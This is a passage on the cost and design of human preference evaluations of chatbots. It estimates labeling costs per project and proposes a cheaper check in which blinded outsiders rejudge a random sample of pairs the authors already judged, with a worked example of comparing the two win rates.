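Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to have crowd workers judge 805 pairs and $3,000 for 10,000 training labels, or about 30 cents a pair in both cases. Their workers took about 43 seconds per pair. The table is calculated for 1,000 labels from each side (roughly what the 2017 backflip took) and 600 comparisons from each side per project.

| Item | One project | Thirteen projects |
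|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' labels | $300 | $3,900 |
| Held-out raters' comparisons | $180 | $2,340 |
| Authors' labels | 12 hours | 155 hours |
| Authors' comparisons | 7 hours | 93 hours |

This comes to a little over three hours for each author. A chatbot that needs 10,000 labels would require $3,000 of outside labels per project and about 20 hours of labeling from each of six authors. Computing adds relatively little for small models, since most of the training methods in Dubois and colleagues' study took under two hours on a machine with eight graphics processors.

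Specialist raters would cost more mainly because they work more slowly. *LongEval* paid $20 an hour for freelancers with long experience reading research papers, slightly less than Dubois and colleagues' crowd workers earned. But if specialists took ten minutes to judge each pair, 600 comparisons would cost $2,000 instead of $180.

### A cheaper check for a small group

A group that can't run the full experiment can skip training a second system and instead have blinded outsiders rejudge a random sample of the pairs its authors have already judged, then report both win rates.

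Using the same pairs also reduces the number needed, because easy and hard pairs affect both win rates alike. That number depends on how often the two sides disagree. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority verdict of three labelers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single labeler. With 23% disagreement, about 240 pairs are enough to detect a difference of 8.5 points. Three outside verdicts on each pair would cost about $216. Many raters should share the work, perhaps 24 people with 30 pairs each, so that no one person's taste dominates.

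Suppose the authors preferred the new system in 140 of the 240 pairs and the outsiders' majority preferred it in 122:

| | Outsiders chose the new system | Outsiders chose the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Authors chose the new system | 103 | 37 |
| Authors chose the baseline | 19 | 63 + 18 |

In the last cell, all three outsiders chose the baseline for 63 pairs, and two of the three chose it for 18. The authors' win rate is 58.3% and the outsiders' is 50.8%. The difference of 7.5 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 13.5, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The paper should report both win rates, and readers who want to know what other people would think of the system should use the outsiders'.

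The sample has to be random. If the authors choose which pairs to send out, or send only the ones they found clear, the outsiders will agree with them too often. A sample of the most surprising verdicts, like the one in *LLM-REVal*, is useful for finding out what went wrong but not for estimating a win rate.

This check can't separate shared taste from knowledge of the source. It also needs a few planted errors to show whether the outsiders are less skilled. If the outsiders missed a factual mistake in most of the 37 pairs that only the authors awarded to their own system, the authors' number may be the better one.
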